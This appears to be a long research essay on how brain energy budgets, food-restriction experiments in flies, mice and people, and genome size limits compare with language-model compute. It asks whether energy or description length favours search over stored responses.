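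The same people also did the task after taking methylphenidate, a stimulant better known as Ritalin. Their glucose use then rose by only 11%, although they earned about the same amount of money for their answers. Volkow and colleagues suggest that the drug focused brain activity on the task. If so, much of the extra energy used without the drug didn't go on arithmetic. The regional measurements also support this. Glucose use rose most in the primary visual cortex, by just over 30%, compared with about 18% in a prefrontal area involved in attention and working memory.

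Blazey and colleagues found smaller and less certain increases in 22 older adults. Thinking of words to complete stems such as "HOU" raised whole-brain glucose use by 8.0%, with a 95% interval from −2.8% to 19.3%. Pressing a button on seeing a checkerboard raised it by 2.6%, with an interval from −7.8% to 13.6%. Both intervals include 5% and zero. The results may understate the increases, since the participants rested for the second half of each scan. Blazey and colleagues suspect that some of the increase came from arousal, because participants had to stay alert for half an hour rather than just lie still.

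For demanding tasks, 5% could be too low by a factor of four. Even at Volkow's 21%, the brain's fixed energy use would be almost five times the energy a task adds.

### Regions, whole brains and whole bodies

Energy use can change much more in a single region than in the brain as a whole. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka put the largest regional increase at about 50%, although oxygen and glucose use rarely change by more than 25%. If a region that normally uses a tenth of the brain's energy increased its use by half, the brain's total would rise by 5%, or not at all if use in other regions fell by the same amount.

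It is unclear whether energy use falls in other regions. During most tasks, the BOLD signal falls in the default mode network, a set of regions most active at rest. Blazey and colleagues found no matching fall in glucose use. In the posterior cingulate cortex, part of that network, glucose use rose during the word task. They found decreases only when they divided each scan by its own whole-brain average, which makes glucose use seem to fall in a region where it rose less than the average.

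Local energy demand might matter even if the brain's total energy use hardly changes. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* defends this view and points out that intense visual stimulation lowers glucose levels in the visual cortex. *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task* describes a similar effect in rats exploring mazes. Glucose in the fluid around cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, dropped by 32% in a four-arm maze and by 11% in an easier three-arm one. A local shortage could limit thinking while the brain as a whole has plenty of glucose. But a drop in the local level shows only that use exceeded supply for a while, not that the brain used a lot of energy.

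A 5% increase in the brain's energy use raises the whole body's by about 1%. Of the activities discussed here, chess most clearly involves search, yet players measured in a laboratory did not use significantly more energy during a game than when they sat and rested. This rules out a large increase in energy use, despite the popular belief, discussed by Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day at tournaments. An increase of 1% would be easy to miss.

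The brain scans are less informative about search, because recalling a word or adding up numbers needn't involve comparing the results of possible actions. The resting condition is also a problem, because people with nothing to do let their minds wander and sometimes think about the future. Someone planning dinner during the "rest" scan is already searching, so subtracting that scan from the task scan removes some of the energy use we want to measure.

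### What the resting brain spends its energy on

Most of the energy a resting brain uses goes to sending messages between neurons rather than to upkeep. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that this signalling accounts for about 70% of the energy used in grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, and 18% in white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring. The exact split depends on definitions. Howarth and colleagues count the energy that keeps a neuron ready to fire as signalling, while Jamadar and colleagues don't, but signalling uses a great deal of energy under either definition.

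The revised energy budget can be used to estimate how little a task changes average brain activity. It assumes that each neuron fires four times a second. About 60% of the total energy then goes to spikes and synapses, and the amount they use should rise and fall with the firing rate. One more spike per second in every neuron would increase that amount by a quarter, which is 15% of the total. A 5% increase in total energy use therefore corresponds to an extra third of a spike per second, raising the average rate from 4 to about 4.3. This calculation is for rodent cortex and is only a rough guide to a whole human brain, but it shows that computation in the brain does use energy. A task uses little extra energy because average activity hardly changes.

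The brain's glucose use can fall to half the waking level in deep sleep, but an awake mammal's brain seems unable to go nearly so low, even when idle. One possible reason, suggested by work that Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite, is that neurons need some spontaneous spikes to avoid a build-up of toxic by-products. Another comes from theoretical work described by Jamadar and colleagues, in which a much quieter brain would respond sluggishly when a task began. On this second account, some of the energy used at rest keeps the brain ready to respond quickly.

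This may not be true of all animals. Reptiles can stay still for long periods and let their bodies cool, which slows their neurons, so Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka speculate that a reptile could save significant energy by not thinking. They know of no study that has tested this.

### What a neuron costs, and what an hour of thought costs

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) provides the best evidence that the brain's energy use depends on its size. Herculano-Houzel divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in six species (mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human). The number of neurons differs by a factor of about 1,200 between mouse and human, but glucose use per neuron differs by a factor of only 1.4 across the six species and shows no trend with brain size. These brains use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion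 neurons.

By this rule, a human brain with 86 billion neurons needs 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. That is about 50% more than the 17 watts reported by Jamadar and colleagues, so these figures are approximate. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, but the average per neuron stays steady across species because the ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons also stays steady.

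Other measures of size give similar results. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that a brain with 100 times the volume uses about 50 times the energy. Synapses are more useful than volume for a comparison with neural networks, because the strength of a synapse is the closest thing in a brain to a weight. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) found that energy per synapse stays almost constant as an animal grows up, even though the density of synapses rises and falls. In the primate cortex, each synapse uses about 7,000 glucose molecules a second.

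All these measurements come from working brains. They show that each extra neuron or synapse adds continuous activity, which uses energy all day, so a larger brain needs more energy.

Someone who thought hard 24 hours a day, using 5% more energy in the brain, would use as much additional energy as someone with 5% more neurons, or about 4 billion. Eight hours of hard thought a day would be equivalent to 1.4 billion more neurons. Selection for lower energy use would therefore save more energy by shrinking the brain a few per cent than by reducing hard thought.

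Hard thought raises the brain's 17-watt power use by 5%, or 0.85 watts, which adds up to about 0.7 kilocalories over an hour. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that slow walking raises the body's energy use by about 100% over its basic resting rate. If the brain's 17 watts are 20% of that resting rate, slow walking adds about 85 watts, and an hour of hard thought uses as much extra energy as 36 seconds of slow walking. If thinking raises the brain's energy use by Volkow's 21% instead of 5%, the equivalent is two and a half minutes. A walker who finds a slightly shorter route therefore easily saves more energy than it took to find it.

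Small amounts can still add up when food is scarce. Quanta Magazine notes that if focusing uses 5% more energy, 20 days of sustained focus would use an extra day's worth of brain energy. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey argues there that mental work tires us because our ancestors evolved to conserve energy. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka are more doubtful that energy explains the tiredness. They cite a study in which a day of hard mental work led to a build-up of glutamate, a signalling chemical, in the prefrontal cortex. If the brain has to keep glutamate below a harmful level, long deliberation burdens the brain in a way that measuring glucose would not detect.

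### The same sums for a language model

A language model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 200 billion FLOPs per token. An answer of 100 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs, and one of 10,000 tokens takes 100 times as much, or 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. This factor of 100 compares a long answer with a short one, and the brain's energy use grows with duration in the same way, since an hour of thought adds 60 times as much energy as a minute of it. The brain's 5% compares the energy that thinking adds with the energy the brain would have used anyway over the same period.

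| | Short deliberation | Long deliberation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy for a person | 0.012 kcal (1 minute) | 0.73 kcal (1 hour) | 60 |
| Total energy used by the person's brain during that hour | 14.6 kcal | 15.4 kcal | 1.05 |
| Compute for a model's answer | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs (100 tokens) | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs (10,000 tokens) | 100 |

The model's row includes no fixed energy use, but real systems have several sources of it. Chips draw power even when idle, and a company needs enough of them for its busiest hours. Suppose a server draws 400 watts when idle and 1,000 watts when busy (invented figures). A busy hour then takes 2.5 times as much energy as an idle one. To match the brain's ratio of 1.05, the idle server would have to draw about 950 watts.

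FLOPs also leave out the energy a chip uses to move numbers around. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* quotes an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. If 64 users share each fetch, each user's share still takes about 1,000 times as much energy as the addition. The energy per answer therefore depends heavily on how many people use the model at once, even though the number of FLOPs per answer stays the same.

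The energy used to read the weights rises with the length of the answer, since each new token requires reading them again. Only the energy for keeping the weights in memory and the chips switched on is fixed. The proposal to match a brain's resting energy with both storing and reading the weights therefore needs correcting, because the energy for reading them should be counted as part of deliberation.

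Long-distance communication in the brain takes up to 35 times as much energy as computation in local circuits, according to an estimate by the neuroscientists Levy and Calvert that Jamadar and colleagues cite. This difference might favour searching within one region over passing each candidate back and forth across the brain, but an energy total for the whole brain can't confirm that.

Attention further increases the compute needed for long answers. For a standard network 10,000 numbers wide, it adds about 17% to the compute per token by the end of a 10,000-token answer, and about 8% on average. The true ratio in the table is therefore closer to 108 than 100. The intermediate results for those tokens also take up memory, which leaves room for fewer users and raises the cost per user.

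In a mixture-of-experts model, the fixed memory requirement depends on the total number of weights, while the computation for each additional token depends on how many of them are used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has to keep all its weights in memory but uses only about 3% of them for each token. The brain has no close equivalent, because although few of its neurons fire strongly at any moment, the others still use energy and most of them fire occasionally.

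### What brain energy corresponds to in a network

The closest match to the brain's energy use is probably a network that runs forward passes at a steady rate all day, whether or not anyone is using it. Its energy use would depend on how many active parameters it has and hardly at all on what it computes with them. Storing parameters alone is a poor match because so much of the brain's resting energy goes to signalling. Reasoning tokens are also a poor match, because a model that writes more of them runs extra passes, while a person who deliberates for longer takes more time but mostly redirects activity that would have happened anyway.

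If an hour of planning uses only as much energy as 36 seconds of walking, energy would add very little to c, the running cost of each bit of search in the toy model from the formal arguments. It would therefore barely raise the number of situations at which search becomes worthwhile. But the ability to search requires neurons, which use a lot of energy. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling in the regions that expanded most in human evolution uses up to 67% more energy than in older regions that handle the senses and movement. The expanded regions support memory and other complex abilities, and they use this energy even when a person has nothing to plan.

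Herculano-Houzel and Rothman argue that the network of tiny blood vessels limits the brain's energy supply and that a resting brain already uses nearly all of it. More activity in one region then requires less in another, and they speculate that this is why people can attend to only one thing at a time. On this view, search would use little extra energy but would displace other useful processing, just as search inside a single forward pass takes up weights and layers that could have done something else. The 21% rise in Volkow and colleagues is evidence against a strict version of this idea, since it suggests that the whole brain can use noticeably more energy than at rest.

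Human planning is therefore weak evidence about what happens when each step of reasoning is penalized. People evolved under an energy limit, but the brain's energy use depends mainly on its size, so it isn't surprising that they kept using search to plan. A penalty per reasoning token is different because it grows with the amount of reasoning. This doesn't affect Hubinger's claim that brains favour fast algorithms, which rests on the slowness of serial steps and not on energy. For an animal close to starvation, even 1% of its energy might matter. If so, we would expect it to think less, or less precisely, when food runs out.

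## Experiments on hungry animals: what is cut when energy runs short

Some hungry animals process information less precisely. It is less clear whether they also plan less, because food-restriction experiments have mostly tested memory or vision. The results are still relevant to the comparison with neural networks because they show some of what a brain cuts back when energy is short.

### Two kinds of memory in flies

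Fruit flies can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. Training with rests between rounds, known as spaced training, produces long-term memory, which requires the fly to make new proteins. Training without rests produces anaesthesia-resistant memory, which is less stable but needs no new proteins. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) compared how long flies with each kind of memory survived without food or water. Flies with long-term memory died about 4 hours (19%) sooner than controls (Fagan, 2005). Flies with anaesthesia-resistant memory survived as long as the controls.

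Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, tested whether flies that are already starving still form long-term memory, which takes more energy than anaesthesia-resistant memory. They gave flies only water for 21 hours before spaced training and for 24 hours after it. The starved flies still remembered the smell the next day, but apparently through anaesthesia-resistant memory. A drug that blocks protein synthesis weakened the memory of fed flies and had no effect on starved ones, while a drug that interferes with anaesthesia-resistant memory did the reverse. Sugar just before training restored long-term memory.

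The switch depends on two pairs of dopamine neurons, whose slow oscillations after spaced training normally allow long-term memory to form. These oscillations largely disappeared in starved flies. Plaçais and Preat engineered flies so that a minute of warmth after each round of training reactivated these neurons. The starved flies then formed long-term memories, but without food and water they survived for about 30% less time than equally trained flies whose neurons did not respond to the warmth (36 flies per group). Activating the neurons did not shorten survival in untrained flies or in flies that received smells and shocks separately, which leaves no memory. The heat and the shocks are therefore unlikely to explain the shorter survival.

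Starving flies still readily form long-term memories of smells that led them to sugar, and Plaçais and Preat suggest that the food more than makes up for the energy used. According to National Geographic's *starving flies must shut down memories or die*, Yukinori Hirano found that fasts of less than 16 hours improve long-term memory in flies, while longer ones shut it down. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* treats learning as an investment whose worth depends on the animal's energy reserves. The kind of memory that takes very little energy typically fades within four days.

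### How much of this is about energy?

The survival figures don't measure how much energy a memory takes, so we can't read the 19% or the 30% as a share of a fly's energy. If 4 hours is 19% of a control fly's survival time, Mery and Kawecki's controls lasted about 21 hours without food or water. The starved flies in Plaçais and Preat's memory tests lived for at least 45 hours on water alone, so lack of water was probably a major cause of death in the survival tests. Forming a long-term memory made the flies less able to withstand it.

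Food intake seems like a more direct measure, although flies may eat more for reasons other than energy use. *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Plaçais, De Tredern and colleagues, 2017) found that flies double their sugar intake early in the formation of long-term memory, and that energy use rises in neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre. *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory* (Francés, Comyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fructose-sensing neurons that are normally inhibited in well-fed flies. Spaced training temporarily lifts this inhibition, which ESPCI Paris's *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* describes as a "false hunger". Sugar then activates the neurons and triggers the release of a hormone that helps consolidate the memory.

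Some of the extra eating may therefore serve as a signal rather than as fuel. Withholding food could also impair memory by removing that signal, even in a fly with energy to spare. The missing signal doesn't easily explain the early deaths in the survival tests, where the flies had nothing to eat after training. Starved flies also need fuel for the memories they do form. Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022), in *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory*, found that the neurons involved switch from glucose to ketone bodies supplied by neighbouring cells.

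Watrobska, Codd and colleagues (2026, *No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees*) tested whether another insect, the honeybee, uses extra energy to form long-term memories. They paired a smell with sugar water eight times, at ten-minute intervals. Over the next 20 hours, the trained bees drank about 1.3 times as much sugar solution as bees that had received the same rewards without the smell. The control bees had not been in the training apparatus, so the smells or the handling might explain part of the difference.

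In a second experiment, the researchers measured the carbon dioxide given off by groups of five bees, a proxy for energy use. In one analysis, the change from before training was about 10 percentage points higher in trained bees than in untrained ones, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 19. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the interval is consistent with training causing a sizeable increase in energy use.

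### Hungry mice see less precisely

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks, until they were at 85% of their normal weight. The researchers recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes. The mice ate until they were full before each recording, so the results reflect the long food shortage rather than hunger during the recording.

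The currents that excite these neurons were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice, which cut the calculated energy for pumping sodium back out by the same percentage. Imaging with a fluorescent sensor confirmed that the neurons were using ATP more slowly. They still fired as often as before, because their resting voltage was closer to the firing threshold and a given current changed their voltage by 22% more.

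But random fluctuations also set off these neurons more easily. Each neuron in this area responds most strongly to lines at a particular angle, and in the food-restricted mice the range of angles that made it fire was 32% wider on average. A computer program using the neurons' activity could tell outdoor scenes from the home cage as well as it could in fed mice, but it was worse at telling similar scenes apart.

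The mice's behaviour fitted this. They had to swim towards one striped pattern and away from another to find a hidden platform. Fifteen food-restricted mice did about as well as 13 controls when the angles of the stripes differed by 10°, but significantly worse when they differed by 7.5°. At 5°, the difference between the groups wasn't significant.

Ten days of leptin, a hormone released by fat, restored visual precision in mice that were still on restricted food. The mice apparently had enough energy for precise vision, but low leptin levels had caused the cortex to use less of it.

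Padamsey and colleagues cite an estimate that excitatory currents account for 57% of the energy used for electrical signalling in grey matter, so a 29% cut in the energy they use saves about 17% of the signalling energy. If signalling uses 70% of grey matter's energy, as Jamadar and colleagues estimate, grey matter's total energy use falls by about 12%. A demanding task adds about 5% to the human brain's energy use, so a brain that made the same saving everywhere would save more than twice as much as it would by giving up demanding tasks. This rough comparison extrapolates from one layer of one region in mice, and food restriction reduced ATP use only while the mice were looking at something, not in darkness.

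The result may not apply to females. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) found that food restriction reduced ATP use in the visual cortex by 24% in males and 12% in females. The neurons' selectivity for angle fell by 27% in males and 13% in females. Only the declines in males were statistically significant. Leptin also fell much less in females, even though they needed a larger cut in food to lose the same share of their weight. Females may still save some energy, but less than males. The male imaging results came from the earlier experiment, so they aren't an independent replication.

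### The energy cost of changing synapses

In *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, Li and van Rossum (2020) asked how much energy a brain would need if it learned the way simple artificial networks do. They assumed that strengthening or weakening a synapse takes energy in proportion to the size of the change. The actual amount of energy is not well known, but they got similar results with several other rules for calculating it.

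They started with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts patterns into two classes. It adjusts its weights after each mistake, often partly undoing a change it made for an earlier pattern, so each weight wanders almost at random. After 10,000 steps of size 1, a random walk ends up only about 80 from where it started, on average. The synapse has then used energy for 10,000 units of change, about 125 times the minimum needed to reach the same point.

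The waste grows as the neuron has more to learn. For a neuron with N synapses learning P random patterns, the ratio of the energy used to the minimum is approximately

√(πP) / (2 − P/N)

With 1,000 synapses and 1,000 patterns, this is about 56. The neuron can learn at most about 2,000 patterns, and at 1,900 Li and van Rossum put the ratio at about 900. (The formula gives about 770, because it assumes that the weights wander slightly further from their starting points than they really do.)

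Their solution, synaptic caching, gives each synapse a temporary part that takes little energy to change and a permanent part that takes much more. New changes go into the temporary part, where increases and decreases can cancel out. Once the temporary part passes a threshold, its value moves into the permanent part and the temporary part returns to zero. If each change is one unit, up or down at random, the temporary part takes about 100 changes to reach a threshold of 10, so the synapse makes 10 units of permanent change instead of 100.

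A higher threshold reduces permanent changes further, but the temporary part fades and may need energy for upkeep. If the threshold is too high, the neuron forgets what it learned before storing it and has to learn it again. The best threshold is therefore usually a moderate one. If the temporary part neither faded nor needed upkeep, the neuron could store everything at the end of training and use only the minimum energy. The same idea works in larger networks. In a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, ordinary training used at least 20 times the minimum energy. Caching could remove anywhere from none to all of that excess, depending on how much upkeep the temporary part needed and how fast it faded.

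The fly's lower-energy memory was one inspiration for the temporary part, but the match is imperfect. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* describes evidence that the two kinds of fly memory are alternatives and that forming a long-term memory actively deletes the other kind. Researchers still debate this, but if it is right, flies may use one store or the other instead of accumulating changes in one and then moving them to the other.

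### What the savings correspond to in a network

Memory formation most resembles training compute, because both produce lasting changes in connections. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* compares synaptic caching to batching, a rough counterpart in which a training program adds up the corrections from many examples before it changes the weights. But most training FLOPs go to calculating the corrections, whether or not they later cancel, and changing a weight by a large amount takes no more arithmetic than changing it by a small amount. The energy use that caching reduces in the model therefore has almost no equivalent in training FLOPs.

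Coding precision resembles numerical precision, the number of bits a network uses for each weight or intermediate result. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data a chip must fetch without changing the number of operations. Similarly, the food-restricted mice's neurons fired as often as before while using less energy. However, the mice's neurons became noisier, whereas ordinary rounding gives the same error every time.

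Neither saving targets search. Shutting down long-term memory may even favour search, because a starving fly stops adding to its most durable store of responses. If energy use is linear, search uses less energy than storage only when storing a bit takes enough energy. The fly experiments suggest that durable storage takes a lot of energy, but they don't give a figure per bit, so we can't tell whether search or storage would use less in a brain.

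Lower precision might harm search more than stored responses, since each imagined step builds on the one before. If a mouse planning a route predicts each junction correctly 99% of the time, it gets all 40 turns of the maze right 67% of the time. At 98% per junction, this falls to 45%. A mouse running a familiar route can look at each junction when it gets there. This is a guess, though, because the mouse experiments tested only vision.

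### Planning after a fast

None of these experiments on flies, bees or mice measured planning. The closest evidence comes from people. van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2021), in *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, tested 32 healthy adults twice, once after a 14-hour fast and once after a full meal. On each turn, participants chose between two rockets. Each flew to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. The participants then chose an alien, which might give them a reward.

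Suppose a rocket goes to its less usual planet and the participant gets a reward there. A participant who repeats whatever worked will choose the same rocket again, while one who thinks about where the rockets usually go will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to reach that planet. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that the model-free system looks up stored values, while the model-based system needs a heavy computation such as a tree search. This is close to the distinction between a stored policy and search.

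Fasting made people more likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded (model-free behaviour), but it had no detectable effect on planning (model-based behaviour). On the scores van Swieten and colleagues used, the 95% interval for the change was 0.02 to 0.19 for model-free behaviour and −0.08 to 0.10 for model-based behaviour, so a modest fall in planning is still possible.

A 14-hour fast is also mild compared with losing 15% of body weight. *Acute Effects of Fasting on Cognitive Performance*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combined 222 results from 3,484 people, with a median fast of 12 hours. It found no meaningful overall effect on performance, but it did find modest reductions after longer fasts.

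The rocket task may also be too simple to detect a change in how far ahead people search. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* describes patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex who looked less far ahead in a game of four-in-a-row. A two-step task similar to the rocket task didn't reveal this impairment, and even the healthy participants showed no evidence of model-based planning in it. In the toy model, a linear energy penalty makes a system try fewer candidates without giving up search. To detect a similar reduction in hungry people, researchers would need a game with more depth, such as four-in-a-row, and probably a longer fast.

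## Counting information: the genome as a limit on description length

An animal can inherit no more information than the fertilised egg contains. Most of that information is in the genome, so the genome's size roughly limits the description length of whatever evolution builds into a brain.

### The count

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to an old compact disc and notes that probably not all of it matters for the brain. If, for illustration, a tenth of it did, the brain's part would be about 78 megabytes.

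In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, the neuroscientist Alexei Koulakov estimates that listing the cortex's connections would take about 280 terabytes. That is about 360,000 times the size of the genome (Koulakov rounds the ratio to 400,000).

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calculates how much information it takes to list the connections in a brain with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron. Identifying one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of all 10<sup>14</sup> synapses takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or roughly 460 terabytes. Specifying the strengths of the synapses would add a few bits per synapse.

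### What the count assumes

Such a list is the shortest description only if every neuron is equally likely to be the target of a given synapse. Real wiring has regularities, and a short rule can describe a very large regular network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. *Constructive connectomics* puts a plain encoding of the mouse brain's wiring at 10 terabytes and argues that this is too high because it ignores these regularities. Even at one bit per synapse, the human brain's wiring would need 16,000 times as many bits as the genome holds.

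*Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* applies a result from data compression theory, that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produce it. It concludes that the brain must be much simpler than a raw count of its connections suggests. This holds for the inherited part of the wiring, but an adult brain also contains information from experience and from chance events during growth. The 280 terabytes is therefore the length of a wiring list, not the amount of information evolution had to specify.

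The genome doesn't list the brain's connections in any case. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, explain that it is unlike a blueprint because no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular connection in the way that each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building. Apart from the make-up of proteins and RNA, DNA mostly specifies how strongly molecules bind to one another, which affects which genes are active in which cells. A recipe is a better comparison, because a cook doesn't need to write down the chemistry of baking. Mitchell and Cheney prefer to compare the genome to the compressed code inside an image-generating network. The cells of the embryo then act as the decoder, but they have to build that decoder as the embryo develops.

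*Constructive connectomics* describes one way this decoding could work. As cells divide, they form a family tree, and related cells have similar patterns of gene activity. These patterns vary gradually across the growing brain, and nerve fibres can follow them. The genome then has to specify how fibres follow the patterns, but not the destination of every fibre.

The egg cell and the laws of chemistry also contribute, so 775 megabytes isn't a strict limit on everything an animal inherits. But the laws of chemistry are the same for every species, so they are unlikely to specify habits particular to one.

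### Zador's argument

Zador used the count to argue that most animal behaviour doesn't come from clever learning. One network for answering questions about pictures needed more than 10 million labelled examples. A child asking a question every second without sleeping would take about four months to collect as many. Many researchers concluded that children must have a much better way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador thought this couldn't be the whole explanation, because colts walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt.

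Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Natural selection should favour such head starts. If one species has 98% of its adult abilities at birth and a rival has 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. But inherited responses work only for things that stay the same between generations. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

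The compression needed depends on the size of the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table marking which pairs connect takes about 91,000 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) counts about 200 million bits in the worm's genome, more than enough for the table. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but a human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

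Zador suggested that the bottleneck might be an advantage. Wiring rules that fit into a small genome must be fairly general, so they are less likely to be tailored to chance features of one environment. In support, he noted that genomes can be much larger than ours. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA, although even that would be about 9,000 times too small to list the wiring of a human cortex. The lungfish also suggests that DNA itself isn't scarce. The tighter limit may be how many useful bits selection can find and protect from mutation, and we can't infer that number from the length of a genome.

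### Passing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Zador, Koulakov and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could specify a working network. In their setup, a large network does the task. A smaller one, the genomic network, takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network. The labels are strings of bits, loosely modelled on the molecules that growing neurons use to recognise each other.

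The researchers started the large network with random weights and trained it briefly on the task. They then trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights, used its imperfect copy as the large network's new starting point, and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the image experiments. For deeper networks, they had to phase in the copies gradually because early copies were too poor to train. At the end, they generated the large network once more and tested it before any further training to measure what they called its innate performance.

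| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Close to trained level | – |
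| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to trained level | – |

Random guessing scores 10% on both image tasks. Shuffling the generated weights in the digit network also reduced its accuracy to 10%, so its performance depended on which neurons were connected and not just on the overall spread of weights.

The transfer results were mixed. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one started from random weights. But the network generated for photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as an uncompressed network trained on the same photographs, although its genomic network had 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data and the uncompressed one in 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower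 than starting from random weights. Compression seems to have kept general visual features in the early layers, while the late layers stayed specific to the original task.

In HalfCheetah, ordinary training often produced runners that tumbled along on their heads or slid on their backs, while the compressed networks ran normally. With gravity increased by half, neither kind did well at first, but the compressed networks adapted much faster. This fits Zador's idea that a bottleneck discourages overly specific solutions.

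The experiment is still very different from biology. Each generation passed its learned weights back to the genome, which real animals can't do. The researchers also counted parameters instead of bits, and they left out the layout of the large network, which they supplied by hand. The greatest compression that still worked well was about a hundredth of Koulakov's figure for the brain.

### Adding randomness

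A real genome doesn't produce the same brain twice. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues grouped neurons into cell types and stored only an average connection strength and a spread for each pair of types. They drew every connection at random from the matching distribution. This extends work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, described in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), in which evolved connection probabilities between cell types were enough to give simulated networks innate control of movement.

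On the image tasks, random wiring did worse than fixed wiring at low compression and better at high compression. With as many cell types as neurons, networks controlling a simulated four-legged "ant" earned, without any training of their own, about 75% of an ordinary trained network's reward. HalfCheetah networks earned about 45%. Performance dropped sharply at around 16 cell types.

Lachi and colleagues also generated 100 ant networks from one genome and tested them on bodies with normal and lengthened legs. Performance varied widely among the networks on both kinds of body. If conditions change unpredictably, this variety makes it more likely that at least a few individuals will cope.

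Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to memory. Their network had to output whether the last few bits of a sequence added up to an odd or an even number, for every length up to a maximum. For each extra bit of length, they added a copy of the same module and connected it to the previous one. With modules of 80 neurons and sequences of up to 40 bits, ordinary training has to set roughly 240,000 weights between modules. A small network generated these weights instead, and its size hardly grew with the length of the sequence. Among networks with smaller modules, those with generated weights were also more robust to random changes in their weights.

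### Does the funnel favour search?

In all these experiments, a short description produced a network that could perform a task without learning it. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that the need to encode the brain in DNA may have favoured search, since a search algorithm is a compressed form of the policy it finds. It can also discover which features of its environment matter once it is there, so it needs less built-in information about them.

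The argument needs to compare the genome with a list of useful responses, rather than with a wiring list as Koulakov does. The genome is tiny next to a wiring list, but at 40 bits per maze, its 6.2 billion bits could store 155 million memorised routes. Even a thousandth of the genome could store 155,000, not counting the information needed to turn a route into wiring. A mouse can't inherit the routes it needs mainly because its ancestors never saw those mazes. The variety of the environment is therefore a reason for search or learning, and it would apply even to an animal with an unlimited genome.

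Innate behaviours are a second problem. Burrow designs, web-building and a rat's fear of fox odour are also encoded in the genome. Web-building might involve some search, but avoiding a smell doesn't need any. According to Zador, most of what insects do is innate. The BeamRider network is more controlled evidence for the same point, since a description thousands of times smaller than the network was enough for skilled play. The researchers didn't look for search inside the network, but nothing in the method required it. A bottleneck favours behaviour with regularities that a short description can exploit, and search is only one way of exploiting them.

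Learning is another. One reply to Demski's idea that genes supply advice for search was that the advice might be a short learning algorithm. Zador gives a similar example of a short wiring rule, which is to start from the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best. This rule takes only a few words to state but a huge amount of computation to carry out, and the resulting network might play entirely from stored responses. A small genome could therefore produce a brain that searches for good policies while learning and rarely searches when it acts.

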